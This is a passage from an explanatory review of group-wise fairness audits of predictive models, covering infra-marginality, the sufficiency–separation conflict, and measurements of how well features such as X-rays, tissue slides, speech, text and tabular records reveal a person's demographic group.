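# Subgroup separability and the interpretation of group-wise performance audits

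## Group-wise audits and the ideas needed to read them

A group-wise audit measures how well a predictive model performs for each of several groups of people, such as men and women, and compares the results. Hospitals, courts and banks use models to estimate a person's chance of having a disease, committing another offence or defaulting on a loan, and a group-wise audit is the usual first check on whether such a model serves one group worse than another. The results are fairly easy to obtain but harder to interpret, because a gap between two groups can come from a poor model, faulty records, or a real difference between the groups that no model could remove. An auditor's ability to distinguish these causes depends partly on subgroup separability, the degree to which people's recorded features reveal their group.

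Researchers also call group-wise audits disaggregated evaluations. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains the need for them with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets every case in the large group right and every case in the small group wrong still has an overall accuracy of 90%. The best-known real example is the Gender Shades study, which found that three commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall. Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination that also covers procedures and documents. They regard most of the famous evaluations as exploratory, because a conclusive one would have to account for every other factor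 that affects performance, and few do.

An auditor can split people by a variable that the model never received as an input, as long as the variable is available at evaluation time. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explicitly allows this.

### What an audit measures

Suppose a model flags patients who probably have some disease, and an auditor tests it on 1,000 patients from each of two groups. In both groups 500 patients have the disease.

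| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. The true positive rate is the share of ill patients whom it flags, here 450 of 500 in group 1 and 300 of 500 in group 2. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, here 50 of 500 in group 1 and 200 of 500 in group 2. The model might not be defective for group 2, although most people who saw this table would conclude that it is and that its developers ought to fix it. We can explain why with a little notation.

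*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses four variables. X is a person's features, which are the inputs to the model. A is the person's group. Y is the outcome, 1 if the person has the disease (or defaults, or reoffends) and 0 if not. R is the score, the model's estimate of the probability that Y is 1. A threshold turns the score into a decision, such as flagging everyone whose R is above one half.

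Among people with the same features X, some fall ill and others do not. The fraction who fall ill, written E[Y|X], is the population-optimal predictor. The chapter *Classification* of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2019) compares it to a lookup table with one entry for each combination of features. The chapter states that no other score based on X has a smaller average squared error, and that flagging everyone above one half produces the fewest wrong classifications. The group-optimal predictor, E[Y|X,A], also has a separate entry for each group A. A trained model that does not receive the group label (a group-blind model) approximates the population-optimal predictor, and one that does (a group-aware model) approximates the group-optimal predictor, each with some error because the training sample is finite.

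A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 turn out to have the disease. Optimal predictors are calibrated over the whole population they describe, but a calibrated predictor is not necessarily a good one. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a more sinister example, in which a bank scores loan applicants by postal district alone. If Black and white applicants from the same district default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in districts with many defaults.

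Another measure, the AUC, does not require a threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Why a perfect model can perform unequally

Suppose that, given their features, half the patients in group 1 have a true risk of 0.1 and the other half have a true risk of 0.9. In group 2, half have a true risk of 0.4 and half 0.6. The model's score for every patient equals their true risk, and the model flags patients who score above 0.5.

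In group 1, the model is right about 90% of the patients it flags and 90% of the rest, so its accuracy is 90%. In group 2, all three figures are 60%. The true and false positive rates match the table above, and the AUC is 0.90 in group 1 and 0.60 in group 2 if a tie counts as half. The best possible predictor would therefore produce the alarming audit. It is calibrated in both groups, it applies the same threshold to everybody, and the disease is equally common in the two groups. More training data would not change the results, because nobody can be right more than 60% of the time about people whose risk is 0.6 or 0.4. A new medical test that sorted the patients of group 2 more sharply would narrow the gap. Discarding information about group 1 until the model predicted badly for everyone would also narrow it, but would not help any patient.

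The cause is a difference in risk distributions, the way true risk is spread across the members of each group. Economists and statisticians call its effect on such comparisons the problem of infra-marginality. On a common legal and economic view, fairness depends on what happens at the margin, where the same cut-off should apply to everyone. Accuracy and error rates, however, average over all the people on either side of the cut-off, most of whom are far from it.

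The problem first drew attention in studies of human decisions. To detect bias in police searches, analysts often use an outcome test, which compares how often searches of different groups find contraband. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls it one of the most popular empirical methods for finding discrimination. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how it fails. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and the police can tell the two types apart within each group. If officers search everyone whose chance is above 10%, regardless of race, they will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The lower success rate makes it look as if officers applied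 a lower threshold to Black drivers, although they applied the same threshold to both groups.

Simoiu and colleagues also constructed two situations in which the usual rates are identical but the discrimination runs in opposite directions. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first, the search threshold is lower for red drivers (30% against 35%). In the second, it is lower for blue drivers (25% against 30%). When Simoiu and colleagues estimated the thresholds directly from 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that the outcome test could mislead in practice as well.

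A later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* works through a milder case from medicine, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affects 11% of the Asian Americans in the sample and 9% of the white Americans. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 79% of the Asian Americans who do not have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who do not. The false positive rates are therefore unequal, even though the rule treats people with equal risk the same way. Different thresholds for the two groups could equalize the rates, but doctors would then screen some people while leaving out others at higher risk. The paper proves that for almost every set of group risk distributions, the policy that is best for patients has unequal false positive rates.

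Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that differences in error rates reflect the shapes of risk distributions more than the quality of decisions. Their evidence on false positive rates is strong. They estimated the risk of violent reoffending among criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants, although the AUC was similar for the two groups (0.76 and 0.75, respectively). To equalize the false positive rates by blurring Black defendants' scores, they had to reduce the AUC for that group to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

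This argument does not explain away every gap. In the 90%/60% example, the AUCs differ as much as the accuracies, and the features are less informative about group 2. "Best possible" there means best for the given X, so the bank that scores people by postal district could have the best possible predictor for its features and still be at fault for choosing those features. An auditor who finds a gap like the one in the table learns that doctors need a better test for group 2, but the audit alone does not establish that the model made poor use of the information it was given.

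### Two standards that conflict

Auditors often use a formal criterion instead of comparing accuracies, and two such criteria matter most for what follows. Sufficiency requires that a given score correspond to the same outcome rate in every group, so that the outcome Y is independent of the group A given the score R. A score that is calibrated within each group satisfies it. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use to predict reoffending, fails it for men and women. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score, according to the later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

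Separation requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, so that the score R is independent of the group A given the outcome Y. Despite the similar name, separability is a property of the features, not of the score. Separation implies equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates at any threshold. Xu (2026) argues in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* that separation is the right standard when the outcome is more common in one group, because it forbids group-dependent errors that the outcome doesn't justify but still allows a perfect predictor.

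The choice between separation and sufficiency became a public dispute over the COMPAS risk score, which *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica appealed to separation. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, appealed to sufficiency, replying that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that the two groups' base rates, the shares of each group that have the outcome, limit what a score can achieve. When base rates differ, no score short of perfect prediction can be calibrated within each group and also have equal average scores across groups, both among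 people with the outcome and among people without it. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves the corresponding conflict between sufficiency and separation.

The 90%/60% example does not depend on that theorem, because its base rates are equal, but its score still satisfies sufficiency and violates separation. When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy both, for instance by assigning 0.5 to every patient, but such a score would be useless to a doctor because it does not distinguish between patients.

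### How groups can differ

Risk distributions differ for several reasons, and an auditor's conclusions depend on which one applies. Pfohl and colleagues sort these reasons by the direction of causation. The features may help cause the outcome, as high blood pressure helps cause a stroke, or the outcome may cause the features, as a tumour causes a shadow on a scan. In both cases, they treat group membership as a stand-in for unmeasured circumstances that vary from group to group, rather than as a cause in its own right.

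Where features lead to outcomes, the two simple cases are covariate shift and outcome shift. Under covariate shift the groups have different features, but the link from features to outcome is the same: the patients of one clinic are older than those of another, yet people of the same age and blood pressure run the same risk of stroke at both. Under outcome shift the features have the same distribution and the link differs. Asian patients, for example, have a higher rate of diabetes than white patients of comparable age and body mass index. (A pure case would also need the two groups to be alike in age and weight, which real groups seldom are.)

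Where the outcome produces the features, the corresponding cases are label shift and presentation shift. In label shift, the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset in which a larger share of the men than of the women have a disease. This is label shift if diseased lungs look the same in both sexes and healthy lungs do too. In presentation shift, the outcome is equally common in both groups but looks different. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes two regions with different referral policies, so that patients in one region have their ultrasound scans later, when the same disease looks more advanced.

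Most cases are probably mixtures. Breast cancer is far rarer in men than in women, and it also looks different on a scan because, as Jones and colleagues note, the density of breast tissue differs. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) finds that the patient groups in one body of chest X-ray data differ in age, in how common the diseases are, and plausibly in how reliably doctors had diagnosed them. The last difference is label bias, in which the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong for one group. It violates the assumption, made in everything above, that Y is the truth.

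Statistics alone cannot settle whether a model should reflect a difference between groups. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, argue that for any dataset one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit equally well, and that the same model or metric can be appropriate under one account and inappropriate under another. For example, a group can have more positive cases in the data for different reasons. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and a model should use it. Unequal access to a dermatology clinic can make skin cancer look more common in one racial group than it is, and a model should not learn that difference.

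### The condition on which the comparison turns

For each of these cases, we can ask whether the group adds information about the outcome once a person's features are known. If it doesn't, Y is independent of A given X. The lookup table for the whole population then agrees with the table for each group, E[Y|X] = E[Y|X,A], and a model gains nothing in principle from receiving the group label. Pfohl and colleagues show that, among these cases, this independence holds in general only under covariate shift.

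Outcome shift violates it by definition, and the diabetes data illustrate the consequences. A model that uses age and body mass index but not race underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. The later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calculates that a nominal screening threshold of 1.5% is therefore effectively a threshold of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients.

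Label shift is less obvious, since the disease looks the same in everyone. For example, a finding on a scan might appear in 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, while half of group 1 is ill but only a tenth of group 2. Out of 1,000 people in group 1, 400 ill and 50 healthy people have the finding, so a person with it has an 89% risk of being ill. Out of 1,000 in group 2, 80 ill and 90 healthy people have it, so the risk is 47%. The same scan therefore warrants different predictions depending on the group label.

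If the groups are of equal size, the population-optimal predictor gives everyone with the finding a score of 0.77, which is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2. The predictor therefore violates sufficiency. It satisfies separation because its score depends only on the finding, which is as common among ill people in group 1 as among ill people in group 2, and the same holds for healthy people. The group-optimal predictor satisfies sufficiency but violates separation. Its scores for people with the finding, 0.89 in group 1 and 0.47 in group 2, are correct, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags 80% of the ill people in group 1 and nobody in group 2.

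Presentation shift breaks the condition in a similar way. For example, half of each group might be ill, with the finding present in 80% of ill people in group 1, 40% of ill people in group 2, and 10% of healthy people in both. A person without the finding would then have an 18% chance of being ill in group 1 and a 40% chance in group 2.

Performance can differ between groups even when the condition holds. The 90%/60% example can be a case of covariate shift. Suppose a blood test has four possible readings, which carry risks of 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% in either group, but members of group 1 only ever have the two extreme readings and members of group 2 only the two middle ones. Knowing someone's group then adds no information about their risk beyond the reading, yet the performance gap is still 30 points. Pfohl and colleagues find that optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance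 under any of these kinds of difference.

Each blood test reading also reveals the patient's group. Kleinberg and colleagues rely on this possibility when they set up their theorem. They assume that a person's group adds no information beyond their features, and remark that this assumption loses no generality because it also covers populations in which people from different groups never have the same features.

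## What it means for groups to be separable, and how separable real groups are

Separability is a matter of degree, since real features rarely divide people as neatly as those in the blood-test example. A chest X-ray nearly always reveals whether the patient is a man or a woman, a record of bank transactions gives only a weak hint, and many cases lie in between.

### Density ratios and group posteriors

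Pfohl and colleagues call groups separable if, for any two groups a and b, the density ratio P(X=x|A=a)/P(X=x|A=b) is large at every combination of features x that occurs with any frequency in group a. Each region of the feature space then belongs almost entirely to one group. For example, if a fifth of group a and a hundredth of group b have some combination x, the ratio at x is 20, so the combination is 20 times as common in group a.

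An observer who sees x and wants to guess the group needs a different number, the group posterior P(A=a|X=x), which is the probability that a person with those features belongs to group a. Bayes' rule links the two:

P(A=a|x) / P(A=b|x) = [P(x|A=a) / P(x|A=b)] × [P(A=a) / P(A=b)]

The odds that the person belongs to group a rather than group b are the density ratio multiplied by the size of group a relative to group b. With a ratio of 20 and groups of equal size, the posterior is 20/21, or about 0.95. If group b is 20 times as large as group a, the same ratio gives a posterior of 0.5.

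Jones and Glocker call the posterior itself "subgroup separability". When the features carry no information about the group, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the posterior equals the group's share of the population. When the features determine the group, the posterior is 0 or 1 for everyone.

Separability requires nearly every member of group a to have a posterior near 1 for a, and nearly every member of group b to have a posterior near 1 for b. The usual shorthand, a posterior close to 0 or 1 for nearly everyone, fails when one group is small. If 1% of people belong to a and the features carry no information about group membership, everyone's posterior for a is 0.01, which is close to 0, but nobody could pick out the members of a.

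### Measuring the distance between two groups

Posteriors vary from person to person, so researchers usually report a summary, such as the total variation distance (TV). If the feature distributions of the two groups are drawn as curves that each enclose an area of 1, TV is 1 minus the area that lies under both curves. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the groups have no feature values in common.

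The best possible group classifier assigns each person to the group with the higher posterior probability. If the groups are equally large, its error rate is half the area shared by their two distributions, or (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between them. When TV is 0.6, it misclassifies 20% of people.

The most common summary is the AUC, applied here to predictions of the group instead of the disease.

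These measures are easiest to compare when a feature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in both groups, with the same standard deviation and with means d standard deviations apart. Everything then depends on d:

- TV = 2Φ(d/2) − 1
- error of the best group classifier, for groups of equal size = Φ(−d/2)
- AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below a point z standard deviations above its mean. At d = 1, the total variation distance is 0.38, the best classifier is wrong 31% of the time, and the AUC is 0.76. At d = 2, the distance is 0.68, the best classifier is wrong 16% of the time, and the AUC is 0.92.

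In practice nobody knows the true distributions, so researchers train a model to predict the group and report its AUC on people who were not in the training data. Apart from chance variation, no trained model can beat the best possible classifier, so this AUC is a lower limit on the true separability. A high AUC shows that the features contain information about the group, but a low one may only mean that the model was weak or the dataset small.

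### Three related ideas

Neither separability nor the fairness criterion of separation implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. The blood-test groups are perfectly separable, but their optimal score violates separation. In the earlier label-shift example, a single finding on a scan reveals little about anyone's group, yet the population-optimal score satisfies separation.

A proxy is a feature that correlates with a protected attribute such as sex or race. A single feature can reveal the attribute, as a name on a résumé does, and so can a combination, such as browsing history (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). But groups can have an excellent proxy and still not be separable. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) tests the features of UCI Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, one at a time. Practically all of the 19,716 people whose relationship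 entry is "Husband" are men. Yet the entry predicts sex with an AUC of only 0.80, which implies that it identifies about 60% of the men. A little under half of the people without it are men, so for them the entry is almost useless. "Wife" identifies women just as reliably, but so few women have that entry that its AUC is 0.57.

Decodability is how well someone can predict a person's group from a trained model's internal representation of that person. It can be much lower than separability, which concerns the raw data, because a model trained to detect disease may discard information that task does not require. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, predicted race from the internal representation of a chest X-ray model with an AUC of 0.64, while models trained to predict race directly from X-rays reach well over 0.9.

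### Why a high AUC is not enough

Two normal distributions with an AUC of 0.98 have means 2.9 standard deviations apart and still share 15% of their area. Whether this is enough separation to tell people apart depends on the sizes of the groups.

For a typical member of the smaller group, whose features lie at that group's mean, the density ratio is e^(d²/2), or about 68. The table shows the results for groups of different sizes if an observer uses the best possible classifier.

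| Smaller group's share of people | Posterior for its typical member | Share of its members the classifier recognises | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 93% | 93% |
| 5% | 0.78 | 67% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.41 | 45% | 99% |

The AUC is 0.98 in every row because it does not depend on group sizes. When the groups are equal in size, a density ratio of 68 to 1 makes membership nearly certain, but when the other group is 99 times as large, the same ratio leaves membership less likely than not. In the definition by density ratio, "large" must therefore mean large compared with the number of times the other group outnumbers this one.

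Accuracy is even more misleading, since it rises as the smaller group becomes harder to recognise. In the last row, a classifier that assigned everybody to the larger group would be 99% accurate. Members of the larger group are easy to classify, and a typical one has a posterior above 0.999 for their own group. Separability can thus hold for a majority and fail for a minority, which is often the group that most concerns an auditor.

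*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports that the language model Claude was right 79% of the time when it guessed people's race from the text of their posts. But 79% of the people who wrote the posts were white, so guessing "white" every time would have been just as accurate. Claude correctly identified 96% of the white authors and did about as well as chance on every other group.

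### How weak clues add up

Many features can together separate groups that no single feature distinguishes well. Suppose each feature is normally distributed, with group means half a standard deviation apart, and the features are independent within each group. One such feature gives an AUC of 0.64, not much better than guessing. The density ratios of independent features multiply, so n of them together act like a single feature with means 0.5√n standard deviations apart. With 16 features the distance is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. With 64 the distance is 4 and the AUC is 0.998. Even if the smaller group is only 1% of people, 64 features give its typical member a 0.97 posterior probability of belonging to it.

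Statisticians know this effect as a problem in causal inference. To estimate what a treatment does, they compare treated people with untreated people who have the same features, so such people must exist. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that researchers like to include many features because they are then less likely to miss an important difference between treated and untreated people, but the more features they include, the better those features predict who received the treatment. The same mathematics applies to two demographic groups in place of treated and untreated people.

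D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study how demanding strict overlap is. Strict overlap is the assumption that everyone's posterior lies between some fixed limit η and 1 − η, for example between 0.1 and 0.9. Under this assumption, no classifier can identify the group correctly more than 1 − η of the time. A group classifier with 95% accuracy would therefore refute strict overlap with a limit of 0.1.

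Strict overlap also limits how much information the features can carry in total. D'Amour and colleagues measure this information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio among the members of one group. By the chain rule for this divergence, the total is a sum with one term per feature, and each term is what that feature adds to the ones before it. No term is negative, so adding a feature never lowers the total, but strict overlap sets a ceiling that does not depend on the number of features. For groups of equal size, the ceiling is (1 − 2η) × |log(η/(1 − η))|, or about 1.76 when η is 0.1.

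A yes-or-no feature that 60% of one group and 40% of the other have adds about 0.08. If such features are independent, 22 of them together exceed the ceiling. Some individuals fall outside the limits much sooner, since a person who has all of the first six features has a posterior of 0.92. Strict overlap can survive as features accumulate only if the average new feature adds almost no information about the group beyond what the earlier ones provide.

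Features can meet that condition if they are largely redundant. If the 64 features above all shift in the same direction and each pair has a correlation of 0.5 within the groups, their combined AUC is 0.69 instead of 0.998. D'Amour and colleagues prove more generally that, under strict overlap, a large collection of features must either be highly correlated or have nearly equal averages in the two groups. Overlap can also persist if the group is related to the features only through a small summary of them, for example if only three of a thousand features differ between the groups.

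Their result does not imply that groups with many features are always separable, because strict overlap is a far stronger condition than the absence of separability. Two normal distributions violate strict overlap if their means differ at all, since the density ratio grows without limit towards the tails. This is true even of groups a tenth of a standard deviation apart, whose AUC is only 0.53. When strict overlap fails, at least a few people's features reveal their group, but how many can only be determined by measurement.

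### Measurements from medical images

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) give the most systematic comparison in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They measured separability before studying how mislabelled training data affects diagnosis. They took five public datasets of medical images, divided the patients into two groups by age, sex, race or skin type, and trained a neural network to predict the group from the image. The AUCs below are averages over ten training runs. The last column, which is not from the paper, converts each AUC into the area that two normal distributions would share, as a rough guide to interpreting it.

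| Images | Dataset | Groups | AUC | Shared area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the eye (fundus) | PAPILA | Men, women | 0.642 | 80% |
| Skin | HAM10000 | Men, women | 0.723 | 68% |
| Skin | HAM10000 | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.803 | 55% |
| Back of the eye (fundus) | PAPILA | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.812 | 53% |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick17k | Lighter, darker skin | 0.891 | 38% |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.920 | 32% |
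| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Under 60, 60 and over | 0.930 | 30% |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | White, non-white | 0.936 | 28% |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | White, non-white | 0.951 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Men, women | 0.980 | 15% |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Men, women | 0.986 | 12% |

Sex is both the most and the least separable grouping in the table, so any claim about how separable men and women are has to specify the features used. Every grouping of patients is easier to predict from chest X-rays than any grouping is from the other images, although differences in the amount of data may explain part of this gap. PAPILA is the smallest dataset, and its AUC for sex has a standard deviation of 0.057 between runs, so a larger collection of eye photographs might well give a higher AUC.

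The shared areas are larger than one might expect. An AUC of 0.95 for race seems to leave little doubt about who is who, yet by this conversion the groups still have a quarter of their area in common. Only sex in chest X-rays comes near to the condition that the features determine the group. (A classifier's scores need not follow normal distributions, and a better classifier might find less overlap.)

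Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can recognise patients' self-reported race from many kinds of scan. This surprised radiologists because human experts generally cannot. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUCs for recognising Asian, Black and white patients were between 0.97 and 0.99. The AUCs were 0.96 for chest CT scans, 0.92 for neck X-rays, 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. Networks trained on one hospital's chest X-rays and tested on another's had AUCs from 0.91 to 0.98.

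Even these results do not make every group separable. In the chest X-rays from Emory University, about 4% of the patients of known race are Asian. A network trained at Emory recognised them with an AUC of 0.969. Under the normal model, it would give a typical Asian patient a posterior probability of being Asian of about 0.57. A network trained on the MIMIC dataset had an AUC of 0.914 for Asian patients at Emory, which gives a posterior of about 0.2. Black and white patients each make up more than 40% of the Emory collection, so those two groups are far more separable in the same kind of image.

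An earlier study of 1,296 patients at one institution reported a much lower AUC, 0.66, for predicting race from chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the method was responsible. The earlier researchers had trained a network on other hospitals' images and then adjusted only its final layers to the new data, which measures something closer to decodability than to separability.

### Where the signal comes from

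Gichoya and colleagues looked for a single feature that reveals race and did not find one. Body mass index predicts race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays with at most 0.61. The networks did not depend on one part of the image, since they usually performed almost as well with a ninth of it as with the whole. They still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, and they did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. This pattern is consistent with the networks combining many faint, partly redundant clues spread over the image.

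Some of the clues to a patient's race may come from how the X-ray was taken rather than from the body. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each of nearly 300,000 X-rays to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Models trained on these counts predicted race with an AUC of 0.77 at best and mostly between 0.6 and 0.7. Shades of grey depend on the patient's build, the machine and its settings. Burns and colleagues therefore also restricted the data to one model of scanner and to fixed ranges of voltage and exposure. Networks given the full images still had an AUC of about 0.99.

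*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) finds that technical choices in taking and processing the images influence models trained to predict race, and attributes this partly to biases in the original clinical datasets. Sutariya and Petersen, reviewing this work, identify the position from which the X-ray was taken as a major contributor. A classifier uses acquisition clues where they exist, but the results of Burns and colleagues suggest that it can do without at least some of them.

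Anatomy seems to matter more than contrast for predicting sex and race from brain scans. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) split each scan into an image of the brain's anatomy and a description of the scan's contrast, which depends mainly on the scanner and its settings. They report balanced accuracy, which is the share of each group that a classifier identifies correctly, averaged across groups. Guessing gives 0.5. Within three datasets, the anatomical images predicted sex about as well as the full scans did (0.93 to 0.96), while contrast alone reached 0.71 to 0.81. For race, the full scans gave 0.86 to 0.97, anatomy 0.81 to 0.90, and contrast 0.50 to 0.71.

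The split is imperfect, since a simple classifier given an anatomical image could still guess which of 15 clusters of scanners and protocols had produced it 42.5% of the time, against 6.7% by chance. The better evidence comes from Avci and colleagues' tests of models on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Predictions from anatomy held up better than those from contrast, which often fell to chance. For example, a model trained on anatomical images from one dataset predicted sex in another with a balanced accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for a model trained on the full scans.

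If part of the signal that separates groups comes from how a hospital produces its images, the groups may be less separable at other hospitals. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a published AUC applies to the population being audited.

How separable groups are also depends on the composition of the data. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) showed this with ultrasound videos of the heart in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. They made race correlate with sex or age in the training data, so that, for instance, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the others were women. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the strength of the correlation. At the upper end, the network was in effect recognising sex or age. Without this manipulation, networks trained at Stanford recognised sex with an AUC of 0.93 but race with only 0.71 to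 0.74. Their AUC for race fell to between 0.63 and 0.71 when they were tested on patients from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart did worse, at 0.54 to 0.60.

### Images in which groups are hard to tell apart

In the heart videos, then, racial groups are not separable, even though the sexes largely are. Separability can also vary considerably within a single kind of image, such as microscope slides of tissue. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analysed 1.3 million slides covering 25 organs from 257,322 patients of a New York hospital system. They trained classifiers for sex, six age bands and five racial and ethnic categories. For age and race, they averaged the AUCs for telling each category from the rest.

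| | Average over organs | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.594 (pancreas) | 0.970 (stomach) |
| Age band | 0.733 | 0.545 (pancreas) | 0.882 (breast) |
| Race | 0.662 | 0.526 (pancreas) | 0.793 (skin) |

Stomach tissue separates men from women about as well as a chest X-ray does, while pancreatic tissue contains almost no information about a patient's race or age. Even tissue from the most informative organ is far from separating patients by race. The hospital system stains and scans its slides centrally, so differences between laboratories probably explain little of the signal.

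Differences in diagnosis could explain more of it. When Chen and colleagues trained on groups of patients with similar diagnoses, race remained detectable in skin, but the AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.728. Balancing the categories in training lowered the average AUC by only 0.018 for race and by less than 0.01 for sex and age.

### Speech, text and tables

Men and women are about as separable in speech as any groups on record. *VoxKnesset* (2026), which presents a collection of Hebrew recordings, reports that a linear classifier identified the speaker's gender 99.9% of the time. The classifier used the output of a general-purpose speech model rather than the raw audio, but processing a recording cannot add information about the speaker, so the groups must be at least as separable in the raw audio. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) reports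 that gender is consistently the easiest attribute to predict from such model outputs and age the hardest, with accent in between.

Text is less revealing, but more of it reveals more. A single post barely helped Claude recognise authors who were not white. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) instead gave a language model people's whole chatbot histories, with every explicit statement about who they were removed. The results are weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed members of a group and false attributions to it. The model scored 0.86 for the user's country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always naming the most common category would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 respectively. For the median user, the first 5% of messages were enough to identify country or gender, but age took 70%. Even with the whole history, gender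 and age remain well short of separable.

Names are unusually informative about group membership. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) checked language models' guesses against the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported when registering. The models were right up to 84.7% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard statistical method, which combines surname and address. Adding details such as party registration raised the best result to 86.7%. In other countries, accuracy ranged from 64.3% for religious sect in Lebanon to 99.2% for Indian members of parliament from reserved constituencies. The American samples contained equal numbers from each racial group, so in an actual electorate, guesses that someone belongs to a small group would be less reliable than these figures suggest.

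Groups in ordinary tables of financial or medical data often overlap heavily. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that transaction data predicted customers' age with 72% accuracy and their sex with 60%. If the sample contained as many women as men, 60% accuracy would mean the sexes were about as hard to tell apart as in the fundus photographs at the top of Jones and colleagues' table, although the paper describes the dependence between transaction data and these attributes as strong.

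Health records that contain only a few columns give a similar picture. Duffy and colleagues predicted whether patients were white from their other illnesses, such as diabetes and heart failure, and obtained an AUC of 0.62. Gichoya and colleagues combined age, sex, disease and build for patients at Emory and reached 0.65, while the same patients' chest X-rays gave more than 0.95. A complete record, with thousands of test results and prescriptions, could separate the groups much better. If one model predicts disease from a handful of columns and another predicts it from X-rays, only the second model's inputs come close to revealing each patient's racial group, even when both models serve the same patients.

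## Why the best overall predictor matches the best predictor for each group

When features nearly determine a person's group, a predictor can apply a different rule to each group without receiving the group label. For example, a single function of a chest X-ray can apply one rule to men and another to women. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that, whatever causal process produced the data, the population-optimal and group-optimal predictors behave alike under separability, as they would if the outcome were independent of the group given the features. The proof takes one line of probability theory, which can also be used to work out how much of the result holds when groups are only partly separable.

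### The overall predictor as a weighted average

Let f_a(x) stand for E[Y|X=x, A=a], the outcome rate among members of group a who have features x. As a function of x, it is the group's outcome link. By the law of total probability,

E[Y|X=x] = Σ_a f_a(x) × P(A=a|X=x)

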